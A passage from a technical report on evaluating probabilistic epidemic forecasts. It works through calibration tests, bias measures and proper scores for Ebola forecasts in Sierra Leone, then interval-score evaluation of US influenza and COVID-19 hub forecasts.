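The probabilities of extreme outcomes matter in an epidemic because health officials have to prepare hospital beds for a bad week as well as a typical one. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16, with almost 30,000 reported cases, researchers mainly at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine produced weekly forecasts of new cases. Their model also informed bed planning in Western Area, Sierra Leone. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (Funk, Camacho and colleagues, 2019) measured the calibration, width and bias of the Western Area forecasts separately, and also scored them with two proper scoring rules. Epidemiologists had traditionally relied on the mean absolute error, which ignores the stated uncertainty.

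The sample is small. The outbreak in Western Area lasted 27 weeks and the forecasts start in week 3, which leaves 24 forecasts to check at a horizon of one week, 23 at two weeks and 22 at three weeks.

### The transmission model and its rivals

The transmission model divides the population into people who are susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, and recovered or dead. The transmission rate follows a random walk on a logarithmic scale, so it can change for reasons the model does not represent, such as safer behaviour or new isolation beds. Each week, Funk and colleagues refitted the model to the cases reported so far and ran it forward from 5,000 sampled combinations of parameters and current conditions. The simulated case counts formed the predictive distribution. The estimated reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, fell from 2.9 in August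 2014 to 0.9 in early December and 0.3 in early February.

Funk and colleagues tested 16 variants that all share this fit and differ only in how they project it forward. Each variant either includes or omits random noise in transmission and reporting, and starts from either the latest week or the week before. The transmission rate either continues its random walk or stays fixed at its latest value, its two-week average or its three-week average.

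The three simpler "null" models serve as baselines for testing whether the main model's added complexity improves its forecasts. The deterministic model keeps the stages of the disease but has a constant transmission rate, and it failed to capture the downturn of the epidemic. The unfocused model assumes that the weekly number of cases will stay at its current level; it is unrelated to the unfocused forecaster in the 2007 simulation. The autoregressive model predicts the next level of cases from the current one and contains no disease mechanism.

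### Testing calibration with counts

Case counts are whole numbers, so even an ideal forecast does not have uniform PIT values. If a forecast gives zero cases a probability of 30%, for example, no PIT value can be below 0.3. The solution is to place each PIT value at random within the jump that the cumulative curve makes at the outcome:

u = P(x − 1) + v[P(x) − P(x − 1)],

where x is the observed count, P(x) is the forecast probability of a count at or below x, and v is a random number between 0 and 1. The formula printed in the Ebola paper starts from P(x) by mistake, which would allow values above 1. Covington and Miller (2025), in *A powerful goodness-of-fit test using the probability integral transform of order statistics*, give the correct form.

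Funk and colleagues then applied the Anderson–Darling test of uniformity. It sorts the n values from smallest to largest and computes

A² = −n − (1/n) Σ (2i − 1)[log u₍ᵢ₎ + log(1 − u₍ₙ₊₁₋ᵢ₎)].

The logarithms become large and negative near 0 and 1, so a few outcomes far in the tails of the forecasts can raise A² considerably. The p-value is the probability of an A² at least as large as the one observed if the values are independent and uniform. Funk and colleagues treated a p-value of 0.1 or more as no evidence of miscalibration, one between 0.01 and 0.1 as some evidence, and one below 0.01 as good evidence.

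By this standard, four of the 16 variants showed no evidence of miscalibration one week ahead and two showed none at two weeks, but all 16 showed evidence of it at three weeks. The variant used for the forecasts published during the epidemic had a p-value of 0.02 at both one and two weeks. The best variant overall, called "the transmission model" from here on, leaves out the noise and fixes the transmission rate at its latest value.

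### Width from the median deviation

The measure of width is the normalised median absolute deviation,

S = median(|X − m|)/0.675,

where X is a draw from the forecast and m is the forecast's median. Half of the forecast probability lies within a distance of 0.675S from the median. For a normal forecast, S equals the standard deviation. Funk and colleagues list it under "sharpness", but larger values mean a more diffuse forecast.

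S is robust to outliers. The forecast in the previous section with 98% of its probability on N(0, 1) and 2% on N(20, 1) has a standard deviation of 2.97 but an S of only 1.02. In an epidemic, this robustness can be a drawback. Suppose a forecast has a median of 100 cases and the logarithm of the count is normal with standard deviation 1. Then S is 89, although the standard deviation is 216 and there is a 5% chance of more than 518 cases. People planning bed capacity need to know about this upper tail, which has little effect on S.

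### A bias measure between −1 and 1

For each forecast, the bias is

B = 1 − [P(x) + P(x − 1)].

B is the forecast probability above the outcome, 1 − P(x), minus the probability below it, P(x − 1). It is 1 if the whole forecast lies above the outcome, −1 if it all lies below, and 0 if the two probabilities are equal. The evaluator averages B over all forecasts.

For a continuous outcome, the bias B is 1 − 2F(y), where F(y) is the PIT value, so the average bias is 1 minus twice the average PIT value. This average summarizes the slope of the PIT histogram in one number. If the forecasts are ideal, B is uniform between −1 and 1, and the average of 23 independent values has a standard error of 0.12.

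The bounded scale suits epidemics because weekly case counts vary widely. The busiest weeks would dominate an average error measured in cases, but B cannot exceed 1 in magnitude for any week. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) describes the measure as more robust than the absolute amount of over- or underprediction, but harder to interpret.

One reason for the difficulty is that B depends on the width of the forecast. If the outcome is one unit above the centre of a normal forecast, B is −0.68 when the standard deviation is 1 and −0.08 when it is 10. Averaging does not remove this effect. Suppose that the forecast is normal with standard deviation s, that its centre is too high by δ, and that the outcomes are normal with standard deviation ε. Then

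average B = 2Φ(δ/√(s² + ε²)) − 1.

For the shifted forecast N(0.57, 1) and outcomes from N(0, 1), the average of B is 0.31. Doubling the forecast's standard deviation lowers this average to 0.20, and raising the standard deviation to 10 lowers it to 0.05. A forecaster can therefore bring the average of B close to zero by issuing wider distributions, even though the forecast mean is still 0.57 too high on average.

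### Two proper scores for counts

The ranked probability score (RPS) is the version of the CRPS for counts:

RPS = Σ (P(k) − 1{x ≤ k})², summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Its unit is cases.

The Dawid–Sebastiani score (DSS) uses only the forecast's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

DSS = ((x − μ)/σ)² + 2 log σ.

The first term penalises errors relative to the stated uncertainty and averages 1 if the mean and standard deviation are correct. The second penalises the uncertainty itself. For normal forecasts, the DSS is twice the logarithmic score minus a constant. It is proper, but not strictly proper over all distributions, because any two forecasts with the same mean and standard deviation receive the same score.

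*Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) notes that the RPS, like the CRPS, is less sensitive to extreme observations. With a standard deviation of 42 cases, an error of 100 cases adds 5.7 to the DSS and an error of 200 adds 22.7, while the RPS roughly doubles.

### Results two weeks ahead

The table gives averages over the 23 two-week forecasts. The width, the RPS and the absolute error of the forecast median are in cases.

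| Model | Anderson–Darling p-value | Width | Bias | RPS | DSS | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | 0.14 | 150 | 0.20 | 50 | 12 | 65 |
| Autoregressive | 0.03 | 77 | −0.18 | 43 | 9.9 | 60 |
| Unfocused | <0.01 | 42 | −0.044 | 48 | 16 | 61 |
| Deterministic | <0.01 | 400 | 0.35 | 120 | 12 | 160 |

The deterministic model is clearly the worst by RPS. The other three have similar absolute errors, so they differ mainly in how they represent uncertainty. The transmission model is the only one with no evidence of miscalibration, but it has the worst RPS of the three. The autoregressive model has the best RPS and DSS.

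The unfocused model has the least bias and the narrowest distributions, and it is badly overconfident. If its standard deviation had been 42 in every week, the second term of the DSS would have been 7.5, and the squared errors relative to the stated variance would have averaged 8.5 instead of 1. The bias is probably low because opposite errors cancelled. A forecast of no change tends to be too low while an outbreak grows and too high while it declines, and the 23 weeks included both phases. Width cannot explain the low bias, because narrow forecasts push B towards −1 or 1.

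For a correct normal forecast, the average absolute error is 0.80 standard deviations. The autoregressive model's absolute error of 60 would therefore correspond to a standard deviation of 75, close to its actual width of 77. By the same calculation, the transmission model's width should have been about 81 but was 150, and the unfocused model's should have been 76 but was 42. The comparison is rough because widths and errors changed from week to week and the transmission model's distributions were skewed. But it suggests that the transmission model's forecasts were too wide on average, although they passed the calibration test, and that the autoregressive model's average width was about right, although its forecasts failed the test.

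A suitable average can hide errors in individual weeks, as in the example of calm and gusty hours. The random variation in the autoregressive model does not depend on the number of cases, so the model's forecasts were probably too narrow near the peak of the epidemic and too wide in quiet weeks.

The biases of 0.20 and −0.18 are each less than two standard errors from zero, so neither is firm evidence of bias on its own. The evidence of bias in the transmission model is stronger at longer horizons, with the bias rising from 0.13 at one week to 0.30 at three weeks and 0.44 at five. Funk and colleagues say the model overpredicted because it projected no downward trend in transmission although transmission was falling, and because the logarithmic scale made very high transmission rates possible.

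B understates how quickly the transmission model's forecasts drifted from the outcomes, because their width also grew, from 91 cases at one week ahead to 230 at three weeks. Under the normal formula above, with ε estimated from the absolute errors, the centre of the forecasts was about 17 cases too high at one week and about 100 too high at three weeks. This estimated shift grew sixfold over a period in which B little more than doubled.

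The two proper scores differ on which model comes second. The unfocused model does slightly better than the transmission model on the RPS but much worse on the DSS, because its large errors were many times its stated uncertainty. The DSS penalty for excessive width is small, since doubling the standard deviation adds only 1.4 to the second term. This helps to explain how the deterministic model tied with the transmission model on the DSS despite an RPS more than twice as high.

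### Calibration as a prerequisite

Funk and colleagues recommend using a forecast only if it is calibrated. An evaluator would first discard the models that show miscalibration and then use the RPS or DSS to choose among the rest. This applies the principle of maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Here it leads to the transmission model, whereas using the RPS alone would have led to the autoregressive one.

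Funk and colleagues base their argument on how officials use forecasts. A planner who asks for the probability that cases will exceed the number of beds needs that probability to be reliable, which a good average score does not guarantee. Funk and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among the best calibrated, the sharpest and the least biased forecast is not straightforward. They also note that a high p-value cannot prove that a model is calibrated.

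That last point is a serious limitation with 23 forecasts. Ebner, Liebenberg and Visagie (2021), in *A new omnibus test of fit based on a characterisation*, simulated how often the Anderson–Darling test rejects various non-uniform distributions at the 5% level. With samples of 30, it rejected a U-shaped distribution 67% of the time and a hump-shaped one only 11% of the time. Based on the variance of their PIT values, these shapes correspond to normal forecasts with about 0.64 and 1.5 times the correct standard deviation. The two errors are similar in proportion, but the test was much more likely to detect the forecasts that were too narrow than those that were too wide. Even with samples of 50, it rejected the hump-shaped distribution only 37% of the time.

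Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the transmission model's forecasts had the right width. The test would often miss forecasts that were 50% too wide, and the comparison with the absolute errors suggests that these were more than 50% too wide. The test can also miss faults near the median. Covington and Miller simulated samples of 200 with a gap in the middle of the distribution, and the Anderson–Darling test detected the gap only 21% of the time, while a test designed for that gap detected it almost every time.

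The p-values also assume that the PIT values are independent, but *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) notes that the PIT values of overlapping forecasts can be dependent even when the forecasts are calibrated. If the dependence is positive, the 23 forecasts provide less information than independent ones would, and false rejections tend to be more common. The autoregressive model's p-value of 0.03 may therefore overstate the evidence against it.

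The way the transmission model was selected also favours it in the comparison. Funk and colleagues chose it from 16 variants by its p-values, then compared those same p-values with the ones for the null models, which were not chosen from a set of variants. After that selection, the gap between 0.14 and 0.03 is too small to support a firm distinction. The difference in RPS between 50 and 43 comes from only 23 overlapping forecasts, so it does not establish that the autoregressive model is better either.

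A strict requirement can also rule out every model. Three weeks ahead, the p-values were 0.03 for the transmission model, 0.02 for the autoregressive model and below 0.01 for the other two, so the 0.1 threshold would exclude all four. But the autoregressive model's RPS was 53, 35% lower than the transmission model's 81, so an official who needed a three-week forecast would still have had good reason to prefer the autoregressive model.

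Funk and colleagues add that tracking calibration during the epidemic would have led them to replace the variant they were publishing. Their retrospective results support this, because the ranking of the variants changed little from very early on. But repeated checks need a different kind of test. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) points out that an ordinary p-value is invalid if the evaluator decides when to test after seeing the data.

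Bosse and colleagues, including Funk, later advised against formal PIT tests in most applied settings because forecast errors are often correlated. They also called the Anderson–Darling test "overly strict", since even slight miscalibration can lead to rejection. The test detects faults too small to matter when there are many forecasts, but still misses substantial ones when there are few. Its result doesn't measure the size of a fault, which planners can see more directly from coverage and PIT histograms.

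The first term of the DSS, the normalised squared error, can also measure how far forecasts are from the right width. *Refining Epidemiological Forecasts with Simple Scoring Rules* (2021) recommends it as a diagnostic alongside proper scores. An average well above 1 indicates that errors are larger than the forecasts imply, and an average well below 1 indicates that the forecasts are too wide. Bias also raises the average, so this measure has the same ambiguity as the comparison between ensemble spread and squared error.

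### Bias in later epidemic studies

Bhatia, Lassmann and colleagues (2021) later used the bounded bias measure in *Using digital surveillance tools for near real-time mapping of the risk* to assess retrospective forecasts of the same epidemic in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Their main data came from ProMED, which collects outbreak reports from news media, officials and clinicians. The median bias was 0.12, and they found no evidence of systematic bias in any week of the forecast horizon. However, the 95% intervals covered only 48.7% of the weekly counts.

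The model predicted too many cases while the epidemic was growing and too few while it was declining, a pattern that the overall bias did not show. Coverage of the 95% intervals was 31% in the growing phase, 40% in the declining phase and 67% when the epidemic was stable. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that interventions reduced transmission during the growing phase, whereas the forecasts assumed that it would stay constant.

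Their assessment included no proper score. They measured accuracy as the average distance between the simulated counts and the observed count, divided by the observed count plus 1. That distance is the first term of the CRPS without the deduction for spread, so it favours overconfidence. If outcomes follow N(0, 1), the ideal forecast has an average distance of 1.13, compared with 0.80 for a forecast of exactly 0 every time.

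Bosse and colleagues included both bias and proper scores in their software package, scoringutils, which the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub used for its evaluations. For quantile forecasts, the package reports bias alongside the weighted interval score, an approximation to the CRPS. In the package's example COVID-19 data, the correlation between bias and the weighted interval score was 0.11. A low correlation is unsurprising because overprediction and underprediction both worsen the score but move bias in opposite directions.

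The 2025 documentation of scoringutils' *bias_sample* gives the formula for B with P(x + 1) where the Ebola paper has P(x − 1). Users who calculate B themselves from the documentation's formula would get a bias of −1 instead of 0 for a forecast that gave the correct count a probability of 100%.

In *Real-time estimation of pathogen transmission dynamics from wastewater*, Lison, McLeod and colleagues (2026) also used the bias measure to evaluate forecasts of virus concentrations in sewage. They forecast SARS-CoV-2, influenza A and respiratory syncytial virus at Swiss treatment plants up to 14 days ahead. They reported both bias and the coverage of intervals at many levels, separating periods of rising and falling infections. In the 2023/24 season, bias stayed above −0.25 when infections were rising and below 0.17 when they were falling. A bias of −0.25 means that the outcome lay, on average,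 at the 62.5th percentile of the forecast.

Lison and colleagues also tested the model with fewer samples. Bias remained small with one sample a week or one every two weeks, but the forecasts became increasingly too wide. Extra width pulls B towards zero, so B could have stayed small even if the centres of the forecasts became less accurate. The average error of the forecast median, in units of concentration, would show whether they did.

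## Influenza and COVID-19 forecasts in the United States

The Ebola study evaluated a few models from one research group, which had thousands of simulated outcomes for every forecast. A forecast hub collects forecasts from many independent teams in a common format, so that its organisers can compare them and combine them into an ensemble. (In weather forecasting, an ensemble is usually a set of runs of one model.) The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has organised an influenza hub, FluSight, since the 2013/14 season, and academic researchers started the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in 2020.

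### Why hubs collect quantiles

Before the pandemic, FluSight teams assigned a probability to each bin in a fixed set, and CDC evaluated them with the logarithmic score. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains that fixed bins were impractical for COVID-19 because counts varied greatly between places and over time. No single set of bins would have suited both a small state and the whole country.

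The COVID-19 hub therefore asked for quantiles, the values that the outcome should fall below with stated probabilities. Each team submitted 23: the median and both ends of 11 central intervals, from 10% to 98%. The format works for counts of any size, and FluSight later adopted it.

The logarithmic score requires the probability of the exact outcome, which quantiles do not give. An evaluator could interpolate between quantiles but would have to guess the shape of the tails beyond the 98% interval. With more than 50 states and territories, about one outcome a week would fall in those tails even if every forecast were ideal. Such outcomes strongly affect an average logarithmic score, so the guess could determine how the forecasts rank.

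### The interval score

The interval score needs only the two ends of an interval. For a central interval from l to u that should cover a share 1 − α of outcomes,

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval).

When an outcome falls outside the forecast interval, the interval score adds a penalty of 20 times the outcome's distance from the nearest endpoint for a 90% interval, and 4 times that distance for a 50% interval. Gneiting's score for the 90% intervals at Stateline was the interval score multiplied by 0.2.

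These multipliers make the score proper. Raising u by one unit always adds 1 to the width, and it reduces the penalty by 2/α whenever the outcome is well above u. The expected increase and reduction are equal when the probability of an outcome above u is α/2, which is the probability that a central interval leaves above its upper end. A forecaster therefore cannot expect to improve the score by moving either end away from the position that matches their beliefs.

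### The weighted interval score

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K intervals with the median m:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) ISₖ] / (K + ½).

The weight αₖ/2 cancels the multiplier 2/αₖ, so the penalty for a miss is the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the interval. The interval's width gets less weight as its nominal coverage increases.

Suppose a forecast of weekly hospital admissions has a median of 100, a 50% interval from 80 to 130 and a 90% interval from 50 to 200, and the outcome is 150.

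| Part of the forecast | Weighted width | Distance of the miss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 100 | – | ½ × 50 = 25 | 25 |
| 50% interval, 80 to 130 | 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 | 20 | 32.5 |
| 90% interval, 50 to 200 | 0.05 × 150 = 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Total | 20 | 45 | 65 |

With two intervals, the divisor is 2.5, so the WIS is 26 admissions. A point forecast of 100 would have scored 50, its absolute error. With many evenly spaced levels, the WIS approaches the CRPS. The hub adds extra quantiles near the ends of the distribution, so its WIS gives slightly more weight to the tails.

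### Width, overprediction and underprediction

The WIS is the sum of three parts:

- Width = Σ (αₖ/2)(uₖ − lₖ) / (K + ½).
- Overprediction = [½(m − y) + Σ (lₖ − y)] / (K + ½), counting only positive differences.
- Underprediction = [½(y − m) + Σ (y − uₖ)] / (K + ½), again counting only positive differences.

In the example, the width part is 20/2.5 = 8, the underprediction part is 45/2.5 = 18 and the overprediction part is 0. A single forecast cannot have both an underprediction and an overprediction penalty, because the outcome cannot be both above and below the median. Over many forecasts, the averages of these two penalties show which direction of error added more to the score. The averages are in the units of the outcome, unlike the bounded bias measure in the Ebola study.

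Bracher and colleagues describe the width part as representing sharpness and the penalties as representing calibration. But calibrated forecasts also incur penalties. Even an ideal forecast misses its 50% interval half of the time, and its median almost never exactly equals the outcome.

For a normal distribution, these unavoidable penalties make up about 59% of the ideal forecast's expected CRPS, divided equally between overprediction and underprediction. The other 41% is the width part, which is the dispersion component from Resin and colleagues' method. It equals σ√(2/π) − σ/√π for a normal forecast, and dividing it by the ideal forecast's expected CRPS, σ/√π, gives √2 − 1. With the hub's 23 quantiles, the width part is 42% of the total.

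The next table splits the expected CRPS of the four forecasts from the beginning of the report when outcomes are drawn from N(0, 1). The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Forecast | Width | Overprediction | Underprediction | Expected CRPS | Width's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, N(0, 1) | 0.234 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.564 | 41% |
| Wide, N(0, 2²) | 0.467 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.656 | 71% |
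| Shifted, N(0.57, 1) | 0.234 | 0.358 | 0.063 | 0.655 | 36% |
| Narrow, N(0, 0.5²) | 0.117 | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.610 | 19% |

The split distinguishes the wide forecast from the shifted one, although their totals are almost the same. The wide forecast has smaller penalties than the ideal one, so ranking forecasters by their penalties would reward excessive width.

A width share of 41% does not prove calibration either. N(1.09, 1.5²) has the same share although it is biased and too wide, and its bias is visible only in the imbalance between its two penalties. The benchmark also changes with the shape of the distribution, so coverage is still needed to judge the width. According to *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025), the WIS can also be decomposed into miscalibration and discrimination.

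### Two influenza models with similar widths

Bracher and colleagues applied the split to one-week-ahead forecasts from two models in the 2016/17 FluSight season. Teams predicted the percentage of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. KCDE (kernel conditional density estimation) bases its forecast on past weeks that resemble the current ones. SARIMA is a seasonal autoregressive model.

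| Model | Mean WIS, in percentage points | Coverage of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| KCDE | 0.25 | 100% |
| SARIMA | 0.35 | 88% |

KCDE and SARIMA had similar width components, so nearly all of the difference between their scores came from SARIMA's larger penalties. KCDE scored better because its forecasts were closer to the outcomes.

KCDE was penalized less than SARIMA but was worse calibrated. Both models' 80% intervals covered too many outcomes, and KCDE's coverage was further from 80%. Its PIT histogram also had almost no values in the two outer tenths. If a season provides about 30 independent forecasts, correct 80% intervals would cover every outcome only about once in 800 seasons, while SARIMA's 88% coverage is little more than one standard error from 80%. Narrower distributions could probably have improved KCDE's score further.

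KCDE's 80% intervals contained every observed value, so the interval score at that level consisted entirely of width. The WIS still included some penalties for KCDE, because values inside the 80% interval could differ from the median or fall outside the narrower intervals.

### When the WIS and the logarithmic score disagree

Bracher and colleagues also compared scores for 26 models from the same season, averaged over places and forecasts one to four weeks ahead. The WIS agreed almost perfectly with the CRPS, so 23 quantiles were enough to approximate the CRPS well. The WIS agreed only moderately with the logarithmic score, partly because of two models, FluOutlook_Mech and FluOutlook_MechAug, that did comparatively well on the WIS, the CRPS and absolute error but exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score.

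The two models' forecasts had fairly accurate centres, but their distributions were too narrow and their tails too light. Under the WIS, the penalty for a miss can never exceed the distance from the outcome to the median, however improbable the outcome was under the forecast. The logarithmic score has no such limit. If a model gives the outcome a probability of one in a million, the penalty is 13.8 even if its median was close. The comparison capped this penalty at 10, which makes the logarithmic score improper, but a few weeks at the cap are still enough to make a model's average score much worse. The same three models nonetheless performed best under both scores.

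In an artificial example, the two scores favor different forecasts for the same outcome. Forecast F of hospital bed demand has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31. Forecast G has a higher mean, 80, and is sharper, with a standard deviation of 26.8. Both are negative binomial distributions, which are common for counts and have a longer upper tail. Actual demand is 190 beds, far above both means.

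| Forecast | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% point | Logarithmic score | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 60 | 31.0 | 118 | 9.37 | 105.3 |
| G | 80 | 26.8 | 128 | 9.69 | 88.9 |

*Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022) gives these WIS values in place of two slightly lower ones in the original paper. F has the better logarithmic score because its heavier tail makes exactly 190 about 1.4 times as probable as under G. Most of G's quantiles are closer to 190, so G has the better WIS.

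G scores better under the WIS mainly because its mean is closer to the outcome, not because it is sharper. When an outcome lies above almost the whole distribution, the CRPS is roughly the distance from the forecast mean to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws from the forecast. G's mean is 20 beds closer to the outcome of 190, and F's greater spread offsets only about 2 beds of that difference. If the two forecasts had the same mean, F would have scored better on both measures.

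According to Bracher and colleagues, G was arguably more useful to a hospital, because a planner preparing for the 95% point would have had 128 beds instead of 118. They add that the logarithmic score may be more suitable if a single badly wrong forecast would do great harm.

### Comparing widths across places

The width of a forecast interval in counts depends on the size of the population and the phase of the epidemic. For example, if a state forecast has a median of 100 admissions and an interval of 80 to 125, and a national forecast has a median of 10,000 and an interval of 8,000 to 12,500, the national interval is 100 times as wide, but both run from 20% below the median to 25% above it.

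The same difficulty affects the WIS. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) evaluates forecasts of influenza hospital admissions up to three weeks ahead. The table shows the results for FluSight's usual ensemble, which takes the median of the teams' forecasts at each quantile. The WIS and the mean absolute error are in admissions.

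| Season and area | WIS | Mean absolute error | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23, national | 2,590 | 3,931 | 57.7% | 80.8% |
| 2022–23, states and territories | 62 | 93 | 46.3% | 81.2% |
| 2023–24, national | 1,804 | 2,890 | 44.2% | 90.7% |
| 2023–24, states and territories | 43 | 66 | 50.7% | 92.1% |
| 2024–25, national | 2,828 | 4,103 | 70.2% | 91.7% |
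| 2024–25, states and territories | 75 | 110 | 61.3% | 91.4% |

In 2024–25, the national WIS was 38 times the average for states and territories, although coverage of the 95% intervals was nearly the same. If an evaluator averaged the national WIS with those of 52 states and territories, the national score would contribute about 42% of the total.

Taking logarithms of both forecasts and outcomes before scoring replaces differences with ratios. On the log scale, the state and national intervals above have the same width, log(125/80) = 0.45. Logarithms also allow rough comparisons between different quantities. For one week in November 2026, CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) for respiratory syncytial virus gave 95% intervals of 1,200 to 3,000 hospital admissions and 0.1% to 0.3% of emergency department visits. The widths have different units, but the upper end is 2.5 times the lower end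 for admissions and about 3 times for visits.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, show that taking logarithms approximately removes the effect of size when a forecast's standard deviation σ is small compared with its mean μ and grows in proportion to it. The expected CRPS of an ideal normal forecast then changes from σ/√π to approximately (σ/μ)/√π, which is the same for large and small counts. In data from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the WIS of two-week-ahead case forecasts grew roughly as the forecast median to the power 0.88, so a tenfold larger median went with a WIS about 7.5 times as high. Taking logarithms therefore removed most of the effect of size but left slightly higher scores for small counts.

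A logarithmic scale also changes which errors matter most. If 200 cases occur, forecasts of 100 and 400 have absolute errors of 100 and 200, but both are wrong by a factor of two, or 0.69 on the logarithmic scale. Bosse and colleagues found that the penalty on this scale is smaller for overshooting a peak and larger for missing an upswing from low numbers. Model rankings based on average scores changed considerably, although the hub's ensemble stayed first.

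Taking logarithms can also change the ranking by sharpness. An interval from 20 to 60 is narrower in counts than one from 100 to 150, but wider on the logarithmic scale (1.10 against 0.41). Coverage does not change, because logarithms preserve the order of forecasts and outcomes.

Zero has no logarithm, so evaluators usually add 1 to every count first. An interval from 0 to 10 is then 2.40 wide on the log scale, compared with 0.69 for one from 100 to 200. Bosse and colleagues found that intervals containing zero inflated the width part of the WIS as a result. Adding 10 instead of 1 would reduce the first width to 0.69 and barely change the second. Bosse and colleagues also warn against taking the logarithm of the WIS itself, which makes the score improper and favoured overconfident models in their simulation.

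Scores on the logarithmic scale are easy to interpret as relative errors. *Near-term forecasting of Covid-19 cases and hospitalisations in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Watson and Maclaren, 2024) converts a score s into exp(s) − 1, so a score of 0.2 corresponds to an error of about 22%.

Treating equal relative errors equally is not always desirable. Bracher and colleagues argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, as it is on the original scale. CDC now uses the logarithmic scale for FluSight. The main score in its *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* is relative WIS, which compares a model's WIS on that scale with the WIS of a baseline that carries forward the latest weekly value. The evaluation still left out national forecasts because of their magnitude.

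Another option is to divide the weighted interval score (WIS) by population, as in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*. This makes regions easier to compare but does not remove the effect of the epidemic's phase. The per-capita WIS for influenza still rose until the late-December peak and then fell.

### Coverage and scores in recent seasons

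Frutos and colleagues also tested "trained" ensembles, which give more weight to models with good recent scores. Some took a weighted median of the teams' quantiles and others a weighted mean. The results for national forecasts in 2022–23 show that coverage can be misleading without a measure of interval width.

| National ensemble, 2022–23 | WIS | Mean absolute error | Coverage of 95% interval |
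|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained median | 2,590 | 3,931 | 80.8% |
| Mean, trained on four weeks | 9,145 | 5,340 | 78.8% |

The mean ensemble's WIS was 3.5 times as high, although its coverage was almost the same. The penalties in the WIS cannot exceed the absolute error of the median, so the mean ensemble's width part must have averaged at least 9,145 − 5,340 = 3,805 admissions, which is more than the untrained ensemble's entire score. This is probably because a few teams submitted extremely high upper quantiles, which can raise a mean substantially but have little effect on a median. The mean ensemble's intervals must have been very wide in some weeks, yet they missed about a fifth of the outcomes.

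Mean ensembles did much better two seasons later, in 2024–25. The one trained on two weeks had a national WIS of 2,272, 20% lower than the untrained median's. Its 95% intervals covered 96.4% of outcomes, but its 50% intervals covered 76.2%, even further from 50% than the untrained median's. Its WIS was lower mainly because its centres were more accurate, with a mean absolute error 23% lower than the untrained median's.

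Models can also score well with intervals that are much too narrow. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* compares forecasts of influenza hospital admissions over two seasons, excluding the national series. The linear pool in the table averages the models' probabilities instead of their quantiles.

| Model | WIS | Mean absolute error | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 95% interval |
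|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries | 31.9 | 47.3 | 40% | 85% |
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 33.4 | 45.3 | 33% | 70% |
| Linear pool | 34.4 | 52.4 | 57% | 96% |
| Median ensemble | 37.7 | 52.1 | 48% | 81% |

MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH had a slightly better WIS than the linear pool, although its 95% intervals missed 30% of outcomes instead of 5%. If its errors were normal and unbiased, this coverage would mean that its distributions were half to two-thirds as wide as they should have been. Correcting the width would then improve the expected CRPS by only about 4–7%. The narrow intervals would have affected an official who relied on their upper ends far more than they affected the average score.

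Narrow outer intervals were common in 2024–25. The *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that most influenza models' 95% intervals covered less than 95% of outcomes, while coverage of the 50% intervals was more often close to nominal. The best model by WIS averaged 128.6, and the FluSight ensemble averaged 140.8.

According to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, the FluSight ensemble's 50% intervals covered 50% of outcomes in both 2023–24 and 2024–25, but coverage of its 90% intervals fell from 86% to 76%. Frutos and colleagues found that the ensemble's 95% intervals covered 91% of outcomes in 2024–25. If both 2024–25 figures came from the same forecasts, about 15% of outcomes would have fallen in the narrow bands between the 90% and 95% intervals, so the two evaluations probably used different sets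 of forecasts. Coverage figures are comparable only for the same weeks, places and horizons.

Seasonal averages can also hide failures at the most important times. In 2023–24, CDC found that coverage was lowest for the week ending December 30, when hospital admissions peaked. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* (Redman and Mullany, 2026) describes a model that did well early and late in the 2024–25 FluSight season but greatly overestimated the peak, and did worse than the baseline over the whole season. Reporting the overprediction component of the score separately for each phase of the season would show this kind of error.

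In *EpiFlow*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested whether measurements of virus in sewage improve forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in Virginia. With these measurements, coverage rose by 20 percentage points in critical phases of the epidemic. Wider intervals alone could have raised coverage, but the forecasts also improved on the WIS, which penalizes extra width.

*Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* evaluates estimates of current COVID-19 hospitalisations in Germany, made before all reports had arrived. Most individual models had small width parts and coverage well below the nominal level, which together indicate that their intervals were too narrow. One model instead had a large underprediction part, which suggested that its estimates were too low.

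## Prediction intervals from machine-learning models

Conformal prediction, a widely used machine-learning method, is designed to avoid the insufficient coverage that was common among the influenza forecasts. It turns a model's point predictions into intervals with the right average coverage, even if the model is poor.

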